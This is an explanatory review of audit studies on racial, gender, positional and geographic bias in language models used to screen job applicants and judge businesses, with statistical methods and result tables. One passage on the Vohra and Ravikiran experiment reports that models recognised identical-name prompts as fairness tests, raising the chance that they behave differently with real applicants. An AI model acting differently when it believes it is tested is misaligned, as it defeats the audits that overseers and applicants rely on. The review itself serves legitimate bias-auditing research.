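# Demographic and geographic bias in language model outputs for hiring and business evaluation

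## How language models judge applicants and businesses, and what counts as bias

Language models are computer systems that predict text. Employers, investors and ordinary users now ask them whether an applicant deserves an interview, what salary to offer, how promising a start-up looks and which city to move to. An answer is biased if it changes with a person's apparent gender or race, or with where a person or company comes from, when the task gives no reason for it to change.

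Researchers have often tested language models for bias in judging applicants and businesses, and their results conflict. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reviews hiring studies in which models favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, scored women higher, or marked down Black men in particular. The results differ partly because the models themselves behave differently, and partly because the studies set different tasks and defined bias differently.

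### How the models work

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation to build up an answer. The probabilities depend on a very large set of internal numbers, which developers set by training the model in two stages.

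During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of existing text and absorbs whatever regularities improve its predictions. These include grammar, but also social patterns. For example, some first names appear more often near "nurse" than near "engineer", and some countries' companies get far more coverage than others. Post-training then trains the model on instructions and on human or automated preferences, which shapes how it responds. Without post-training, a model given a résumé and a question about it might continue the résumé instead of answering. Developers also use post-training to discourage answers that look prejudiced.

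Pretraining and post-training can push a model's bias in opposite directions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, suggest that pretraining text tilts models towards White applicants and that post-training has since pushed several of them the other way. They compared finished models released in different years and did not examine the stages separately, so this is a hypothesis that fits their data.

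### What people ask the models to do

The simplest hiring task is a yes-or-no screen. Gao and colleagues gave each model a job posting (firm, title, location and date) and one candidate profile, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer in one word. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model returned its most probable answer. This setup can hide part of a name's effect. If a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80%, the applicant still gets an interview, whereas a drop from 55% to 45% leads to a rejection. Differences therefore show up mainly among borderline applicants.

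Other systems rank applications without writing any text. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulates one using embedding models, which are language models adapted to turn a document into a long list of numbers. Each résumé's score is the cosine similarity between the job description's list, **a**, and the résumé's list, **b**. This is calculated as (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|) and reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Wilson and Caliskan then selected the top 10% of résumés for each job description. The applicant's name is part of the résumé text, so it affects **b** along with the degrees and work history.

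Open-ended tasks allow more differences that no single score captures. Keita and colleagues had five models read each application, estimate a salary, list ten suitable job titles in order and write a short recommendation. An employer can also ask for a summary and read it instead of the application. Two applicants can receive the same salary estimate while the text calls one warm and the other decisive.

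Models judge businesses and places in the same way they judge applicants. An investor might ask a model to score a pitch or assess a company's prospects, a purchasing manager might ask for a list of suppliers, and a family might ask which neighbourhood to live in. An important difference is that a résumé contains most of the information the model needs, while a question about a city or supplier often contains almost none, so the model has to rely on what it retained from pretraining. If the training text contained little about a place, the answer may lack detail or be wrong even when no preference is involved.

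### How many employers use AI in hiring

Estimates of the share of employers using AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly all. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their American professional association, 39% said that their HR departments had adopted AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

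Surveys of hiring managers give much higher numbers. In a poll by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring or recruiting (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 2026). WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a similar share, and adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring.

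These surveys measured different things. "Somewhere in hiring" covers a manager who drafts a job advert with a chatbot, while SHRM asked about tools that an HR department had adopted. SHRM's survey is probably the best guide for ordinary employers because it breaks down the uses, though SHRM sells AI courses and so is not a neutral source. Common uses include résumé parsing, interview scheduling and matching candidates to jobs, and only some of these involve judging a person. None of the surveys separates language models from older software. Overall AI use is lower in the European Union, where 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The share that used it for hiring can be no higher than that.

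Large employers receive a disproportionate number of applications, so the share of applicants who encounter an automated system is probably larger than the share of employers that use one. It is unknown how many of those applicants a language model scores rather than sorts or schedules.

### Demographic bias and geographic bias

Demographic bias is a systematic change in a model's output caused by a person's apparent gender, race or ethnicity when qualifications are the same. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that identical requests can return different answers, and that rewording a prompt or making an edit with no demographic content can also change the result. One pair of applications with different outcomes is therefore weak evidence of bias, so researchers run thousands of pairs and check whether the differences tend to favor one group.

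The word "apparent" matters too, because the model's input is a name, not the person. Names also hint at education, income and citizenship, so an experiment that swaps Emily for Lakisha may pick up a reaction to class as well as to race. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a large field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, offers some reassurance about human employers. It compared individual first names within each combination of race and sex and could not detect any difference in how often employers responded. Language models may not react to names in the same way.

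Geographic bias is a systematic change or error in output that is tied to the place a person, company or question comes from and that the task does not justify. It is harder to pin down than demographic bias, since place is often relevant. Three situations look alike from the outside:

- A model suggests a lower salary for the same job in a cheaper city. If local employers really pay less, the model has used location correctly.
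- A model understates the revenue of a Vietnamese manufacturer, or invents a supplier that does not exist. This is a factual error, and a researcher can check it against records.
- A model rates one business plan higher when the founder's country changes and nothing else does. If the country has no bearing on the plan's chances, this is a preference, and it harms the founder who loses by it.

The third case is difficult because country does bear on many business judgements, through currency risk, courts, taxes and the size of the home market. A score that changes with the country is therefore weaker evidence of bias than one that changes with the first name, and a careful study has to show either that the country was irrelevant or that the model adjusted the score by more than the facts support. Similarly, a model may be accurate when it suggests lower pay for a job in a low-wage region,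 but not when it does so for an applicant who was born in a low-wage country and lives near the office.

Demographic and geographic bias overlap. American employment law protects national origin as well as race and sex, so marking down an applicant for a foreign background can be both geographic bias and unlawful discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan note that a model can infer a person's social identity from a location, so favouring some neighbourhoods over others can have the effect of favouring some races.

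### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A system can be unfair by treating identical applicants differently or by producing different results for real groups, and it can do either without the other. A model that rewards unbroken employment gives a man and a woman with the same record the same score, but it advances fewer women if more of the women in the pool have taken time out to care for children. A model that deducts a few points from every Black applicant's score may still advance both groups at equal rates if the Black applicants in that pool have stronger records, and the overall rates would then not show the penalty.

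US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids. Disparate impact means that a practice which is neutral on its face disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Kline and colleagues illustrate both with lawsuits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. In one, the agency sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test that it said had a disparate impact on women. In the other, it alleged disparate treatment after employees at two branches of a retail chain told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. As the second case illustrates, the law applies whichever group is disadvantaged. Likewise, a model that favours women or Black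 applicants over equally qualified men or White applicants shows demographic bias just as much as one that does the reverse.

The motive for discrimination matters less than one might expect, which makes the concept easier to apply to software. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, where an employer dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, where an employer uses group membership to estimate how productive a stranger will be. Both typically involve disparate treatment. EEOC guidance, following a 1977 Supreme Court case, also allows investigators to infer a discriminatory motive from the difference in treatment itself, so a complainant can open a case without explicit evidence of intent. Kline and colleagues say it is unclear whether experimental statistics alone could win such a case.

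Experiments that change only a name measure something close to disparate treatment. Measuring disparate impact requires data on a real or realistic applicant pool. Auditors often use such data to compute an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Wilson and Caliskan cite an Amazon recruiting tool that, as the company revealed in 2018, had penalised graduates of all-women's colleges. The college served as a proxy, a detail from which a model can infer a person's group without being told it. A test that swapped only first names could have missed this problem.

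### How human employers do

A gap in a model's decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how people perform at the same task. Economists have measured this with paired-application tests, in which they send employers applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups advance.

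In the best-known test, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5%.

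Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale and published the results in 2022. They chose 108 of the largest US employers and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. They randomly assigned work histories, schools and other details, then recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days. Across 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

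The proportional gap is 9% in the later experiment, compared with 50% in the 2004 study, mostly because employers in the later experiment contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants. A similar gap in percentage points was therefore a much smaller proportion of the rate for Black applicants. Two intervening studies, by John Nunley and colleagues and by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points, or 17% and 23% of the rate for Black applicants. Anyone who compares a model with human employers has to choose between points and proportions. For the same gap in points, a model that accepts most applicants will look less biased in proportional terms than one that accepts few.

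Later papers disagree about the size of the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found. Keita and colleagues quote 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points and describe it as the gap that remains "after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects", meaning a comparison within the same employer and type of job. The main text of the original paper contains no such estimate. When Kline and colleagues separate the influence of the firm from that of the job title, they report a mean gap of 1.96 points. The number 1.6 appears in two other places, neither of which is the headline result. One is a regression that lets the racial gap vary with other traits, where 1.6 points is the gap for a baseline applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on the résumé). The other is an alternative statistical model in the appendix, which gives an average gap of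 1.64 points across firms.

The right human benchmark from this experiment is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues measured practically the same gap for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 2.12 points in favour of White names, although they wrote that it exceeds the human figure.

Averages also hide large differences between employers. Kline and colleagues estimated that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost zero, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), graded 97 of the companies by name. The average racial gap in contact rates was 24% among employers with the worst grade and 3% among those with the best. An applicant who faces a biased firm can in principle try a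 fairer one, but this becomes harder if many firms screen with the same language model, because any bias in the model would affect applicants at all of them.

These results are an imperfect "human" baseline because software may have screened some of the applications. The experiment ran from October 2019 to April 2021, before employers had today's language models, but 83 of the 108 firms took applications through outside software platforms, some of which advertise automated screening. The standard deviation of racial gaps was 0.6 percentage points across platforms, compared with 1.9 across firms. Kline and colleagues conclude that platforms explain 0.1% of the variation between firms, but their standard deviations imply about 10%, which is still a small part. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs at very large companies, and it recorded employers' first contact with applicants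 but not interviews, offers or pay.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Studies of language models use the paired-application test and variations on it. Changing only the name shows whether the name causes a different decision. Adding a realistic job advert or company description shows whether the result, or an attempted correction, still holds outside a bare prompt. Removing the name but leaving in a language, college or hobby shows whether the model infers the applicant's group from those details. Asking for a salary or a written assessment reveals gaps that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

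For places and companies, the main tool is the entity swap, which changes only the name of a country or company in a text and checks whether the model's judgement changes. A swap cannot show whether a changed judgement is an error or a defensible use of location, but comparing the model's forecasts with what later happened to the companies can. Finding the cause requires evidence from inside the system, such as comparisons of a model before and after post-training, or of models trained on text from different countries.

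All of these tests use invented cases or controlled prompts. Data on real applicants show how groups fare in an actual pool, but leave the cause of any difference uncertain because real applicants differ in more than their names. Experiments with human recruiters test whether recruiters follow a biased recommendation, which testing a model alone cannot show.

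## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

A paired-application test is easier to run on a language model than on an employer. A recruiter would notice two applications that differed only in name, so economists have to vary the layout and wording too. Researchers can give a model each application in a fresh session, with no record of the previous one, so they can change only the name and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

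In June 2026, Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models by changing only the applicant's name. The only model from 2023 favoured White names, while the later ones either showed no gap or favoured Black names. Other experiments have found different patterns, sometimes in the same model, probably because each team used different names and worded its question differently.

### How the test works

Gao and colleagues selected 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs to match the mix of large firms in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each posting they invented four candidates, each with an age, a degree and a work history that suited the area and industry. They made two copies of every candidate and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, using lists from earlier field experiments. After they excluded postings with missing details, 6,006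 postings remained, with 24,024 pairs of candidates. Each model read the 48,048 profiles one at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

A pair can end in four ways: the model advances both copies, only the White-named copy, only the Black-named copy, or neither. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the number of pairs with each outcome, and *n* the total. The callback rate is then (*a* + *b*)/*n* for White names and (*a* + *c*)/*n* for Black names. Subtracting the second from the first removes *a*:

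callback gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White-named copy in 953 and only the Black-named copy in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The model gave both copies the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, about 94% of the total.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be luck. If names had no effect, each pair with different answers would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name. Out of 1,396 tosses, about 698 should go each way, and a count more than about 37 away from that would be unusual. GPT-3.5-turbo's count of 953 is 255 away. The test turns this into a single number:

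χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that pairs come in whole numbers. If names had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would practically never reach 185.6.

McNemar's statistic uses only the pairs in which the two copies got different answers, because a pair with matching answers doesn't show which name the model prefers. If the researchers had added 10,000 candidates so strong that both copies always passed, the callback gap would have fallen from 2.12 to 1.50 points, but the statistic would have stayed the same. The statistic therefore measures how confident one can be that a preference exists, but judging how much it matters in a particular pool of applicants requires the gap.

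McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true here because four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew random samples of whole postings and recalculated the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 95% of the recalculated gaps fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points, so the result does not depend on a few unusual jobs.

### Results for later models

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no detectable gap. Seven of the nine results remain significant under a stricter threshold that allows for the occasional false positive likely when testing many models.

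The gender test covered thirteen of the fourteen models and compared male and female versions of the same candidate, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other twelve models, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two showed no gap.

In these selected results, positive gaps favour White names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women. Gaps marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

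| Model and release date | Share advanced in race test | Pairs where only the White name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
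| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

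A model can respond to names and still show only a small gap between groups. GPT-oss-120b gave the two copies different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, but these differences favoured each group about equally often, so they almost cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs, but it favoured the Black name almost twice as often as the White one, so its gap is larger. Gemma is therefore more biased between groups, but GPT-oss-120b is more likely to give an individual applicant an arbitrary decision. Some of these differences may be unrelated to names, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

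Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about 25% of applicants in the gender test. With a gap of 5.80 points, that works out to roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The ratio of those rates, called the impact ratio, is about 0.79, just below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98 because the model advanced nearly everyone.

Gao and colleagues also argue that racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would suggest a common cause in post-training. Their figures don't support this very well. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no detectable racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and only a modest gender gap.

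The study has other weaknesses. Its only model from before 2024 is GPT-3.5-turbo, so the "reversal" could be peculiar to that model. Many of the later models are small or inexpensive versions, and size may affect the result. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap. The researchers also switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers, and they gave the models each job's title but not its duties or requirements.

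GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the candidates were similar. The paper does not explain this difference, and most of the other models advanced nearly the same share in both tests. Something besides the names may have changed between the two runs, so the results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less weight.

### GPT-3.5 in other experiments

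The claim that models have changed direction depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, and two studies from 2024 found different patterns in GPT-3.5.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, describes the first experiment, which used real applications for teaching jobs at a large school district in Texas. The researchers obtained the applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed with software. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, by changing names, pronouns and other direct signs of identity. Eight models summarised each candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

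The models scored women moderately higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which showed roughly average differences, to check whether the pattern depended on details of the task. It persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not matching teachers to the local students.

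In the second study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. They assigned work experience, education and skills at random, so that no group had better qualifications on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and White women 0.22 higher, but Black men scored 0.30 lower.

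Overall, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model for all applicants together, so their results could hide a similar difference between men and women.

Average differences of a third of a point on a 100-point scale can affect who gets hired. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.30 points could mean that 6% of Black men's résumés lost five points and the rest lost nothing. An and colleagues calculated that if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get the job than similar White men, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely and White women 1.4 points more likely. The researchers later extended the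 test to five models and reported in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five favoured women and most penalised Black men.

GPT-3.5 favoured women in both of these studies, but men in the one by Gao and colleagues. Other models from the same period also favoured women. When Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had ten models score real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, seven scored men lower in at least one industry. This makes it doubtful that models in general favoured men until 2023 and women afterwards. The evidence that racial bias reversed is also weaker than one study suggests, because GPT-3.5's treatment of Black applicants varied between experiments.

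The cut-off may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' test, so the gap there depends on who fell into the bottom tenth. An and colleagues used a cut-off of 80, which only the top third reached. A name could plausibly hurt an applicant at one of these points and help at the other. In the unaltered teaching applications, the direction of the gap changed with the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to get the top score of 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. The sample was too small for precise estimates, and these differences could reflect real differences in qualifications.

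Gao and colleagues also required a one-word answer, while Gaebler and colleagues had the model summarise the candidate before giving a score. The summary probably doesn't explain the different results, because GPT-3.5 showed the same general pattern when Gaebler and colleagues left it out. The three teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several. It is unclear which of the remaining differences matters most.

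### How the choice of names affects the result

The strongest evidence of a preference for White names comes from embedding models, which score résumés by numerical similarity, and it also shows how much results can depend on the names researchers pick. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) added names to 554 publicly available résumés and used three embedding models to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American, and only the first name varied. For each model and occupation, the researchers checked whether one group appeared in the top 10% of résumés more often than chance would explain.

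White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and every comparison between them and White men favoured the White men. These percentages count tests rather than applicants, so they are not comparable with a callback gap. A model that gave White names a tiny but reliable advantage in every occupation would favour them in 100% of tests.

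For the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan chose White first names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black ones, roughly in line with the relative sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the tests with White names that were only as common as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names having an advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White names may therefore have been a preference for common names. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that the number of tokens in a name can affect a model's output, and uncommon names tend to have more tokens.

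Both lists of names are useful. White applicants in a real American pool are more likely to have names that are common in text, so a system that favors common names would disadvantage Black applicants even if it did not respond to race itself. Names of equal frequency are better for testing whether the model responds to race itself, but a White name as rare as a typical Black name may be unusual in other ways. The matched list includes Wilbert, Bennie and Rebeca, which might suggest an older or a Hispanic applicant.

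A model can favor one name over another even within the same demographic group. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) used only common names of White Americans, and Claude 3 Haiku still chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%). If a study uses only a few names per group, preferences for particular names could look like racial or gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan used forty first names per group when they tested race and gender separately, and twenty for each combination of the two. Using this many names reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

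The type of model may also matter. Developers had adapted these three embedding models to match documents, whereas they train chatbots to avoid answers that look prejudiced. The preference for White names in 2024 therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the opposite preference that Gao and colleagues found in chatbots released that year.

### Choosing between two applicants

Employers may also ask a model to compare candidates directly, which can turn a very slight preference into a noticeable one. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender had better CVs overall.

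The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 significantly favoured women. The models favoured women in every profession, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels between the two CVs.

Swapping the names between the two CVs makes it possible to estimate how often the name decided the outcome. A model that judged only the CVs would choose the same CV both times, and so pick the woman once and the man once. Women's share of the selections can exceed 50% only if the female name wins both rounds in more pairs than the male name does. An overall share of 56.9% implies a difference of about 14% of pairs, so the model chose whichever CV had the woman's name in at least about 14% of pairs.

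The same models showed almost no gender gap when they rated the CVs separately. The average ratings in the preprint of the same title, Rozado (2025), were 8.61 out of 10 for men and 8.65 for women, and no individual model showed a significant difference. This is probably because a model can give two similar CVs the same rating, but when it has to choose one, a tiny preference is enough to determine its choice. An employer who asks a model to pick between finalists could therefore get a much larger gender gap than one who asks the same model for scores.

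### The effect of which applicant comes first

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender in Rozado's experiment. The 22 models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them significantly preferred whoever came first. This preference did not create the gender gap, because men and women came first equally often. But order effects can hide a gender gap in some experiments, even when the researcher balances the order.

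A model's preference for the candidate listed first can hide a gender preference, as in this example adapted from Yin and colleagues. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.1 points to a candidate's score and being listed first adds 0.2. The woman wins by 0.3 when she is first, and the man wins by 0.1 when he is first. At a temperature of zero, each wins once, so the test shows no gender gap even though the model favors the woman. At a higher temperature, the model's choices vary, and the woman would win more often over many repeats because her lead is larger. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend repeating comparisons at a higher temperature when the order changes the answer.

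The researchers found much larger order effects than gender effects in three models. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate listed in the position it favored 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. They had deliberately picked closely matched résumés, for which order matters most, so the order effect would probably be weaker in an ordinary pool of applicants.

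Models sometimes prefer the second candidate. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that four newer models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first.

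The quality of the résumés might explain why these studies found different effects of order. The résumés in Rozado's experiment were strong, with average ratings above 8.6 out of 10, and models favoured the first. Roy and colleagues used basic résumés that met only the minimum requirements for each job, and some versions did not meet even those. This fits the pattern that Yin and colleagues describe, but the studies used different models, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

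Order effects cannot explain the reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, because Gao and colleagues showed each model one candidate at a time. Such effects do matter for employers who use a model to rank applicants. Software that lists applications alphabetically or by arrival time could give some people an advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

### Tests of more recent models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most direct check on newer and larger models, found no clear bias by race or gender. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried 40 different names on each of twelve unnamed résumés, with five names for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. The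 researchers ran similar tests for loans and emergency medical care.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models advanced 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points. The margin of error extended to about half a percentage point, so an average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's is very unlikely. The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after this correction.

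These results are consistent with at least some of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the earlier experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their hiring gap over five models, so a one-point gap in one model would move the average by only 0.2 points. Twelve résumés also cover far fewer situations than thousands of job postings do.

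Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them could reverse the direction of bias. An earlier study of charitable aid, by Lukk, had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking them. The new experiment found no such reversal in hiring. If ranking put Black applicants at any disadvantage, it was smaller than about 0.05 places in a group of four. For these newer models, at least, the difference between rating and ranking does not explain the conflicting results.

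The experiment also revealed a problem with showing a model several identical applications together. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. When the researchers asked what the request was for, 89% of the models' answers described a test of fairness or bias. A model that identifies a request as a test may behave differently when screening real applicants. The models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were suppressing a racial preference. To make the purpose less obvious, the researchers mixed candidates of different quality and varied which names went with the stronger résumés. In this version, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial or ethnic group.

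Most of this evidence concerns American names, but Roy and colleagues ran a similar experiment for India. They compared surnames linked to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference overall. Some individual scores differed sharply, however. GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same IT résumé, but 55 and 78 after the researchers removed two required qualifications from both versions. Other examples went in the opposite direction, and the researchers selected these cases from a large number of scores after seeing the results. The cases are therefore better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

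When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no decision can therefore stay the same when the score changes, so a yes-or-no test that finds no gap between names is only weak evidence that the model would treat them equally when it scores or ranks applicants.

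## Experiments that add realistic job details, and attempts to correct the bias

The simplest way to correct a biased model is to tell it not to discriminate, and in early tests this worked. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave a model short invented scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. They then added a sentence or two to the end of the question. Some versions told the model to ignore demographic details, some warned that discrimination is illegal, and some repeated the word "really" in asking it not to discriminate. Instructions like these removed most of the measured bias, and a team led by Akshaj Veldanda got a similar result with real résumés.

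Karvonen and Marks (June 2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that instructions to avoid bias often fail when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They also tested a correction applied inside the model instead of through the prompt.

### What happened when the prompt named an employer

Karvonen and Marks used about 110 to 120 real résumés from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. The model acted as a screener and answered yes or no to an interview. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

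- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and arbitrary requirements
- a long statement about neutrality and equal opportunity

The simple prompt contained little else. The realistic prompt named the employer and included text about company culture from its public careers page. The table shows results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions. A negative gap means a model favoured Black or female applicants.

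| Model | Share advanced, simple | Share advanced, Meta | Race gap, simple (points) | Race gap, Meta (points) | Gender gap, Meta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −1.9 | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | +0.7 | −10.3 | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | −1.1 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | −0.5 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | −1.1 | −6.6 | −6.1 |
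| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | −0.5 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
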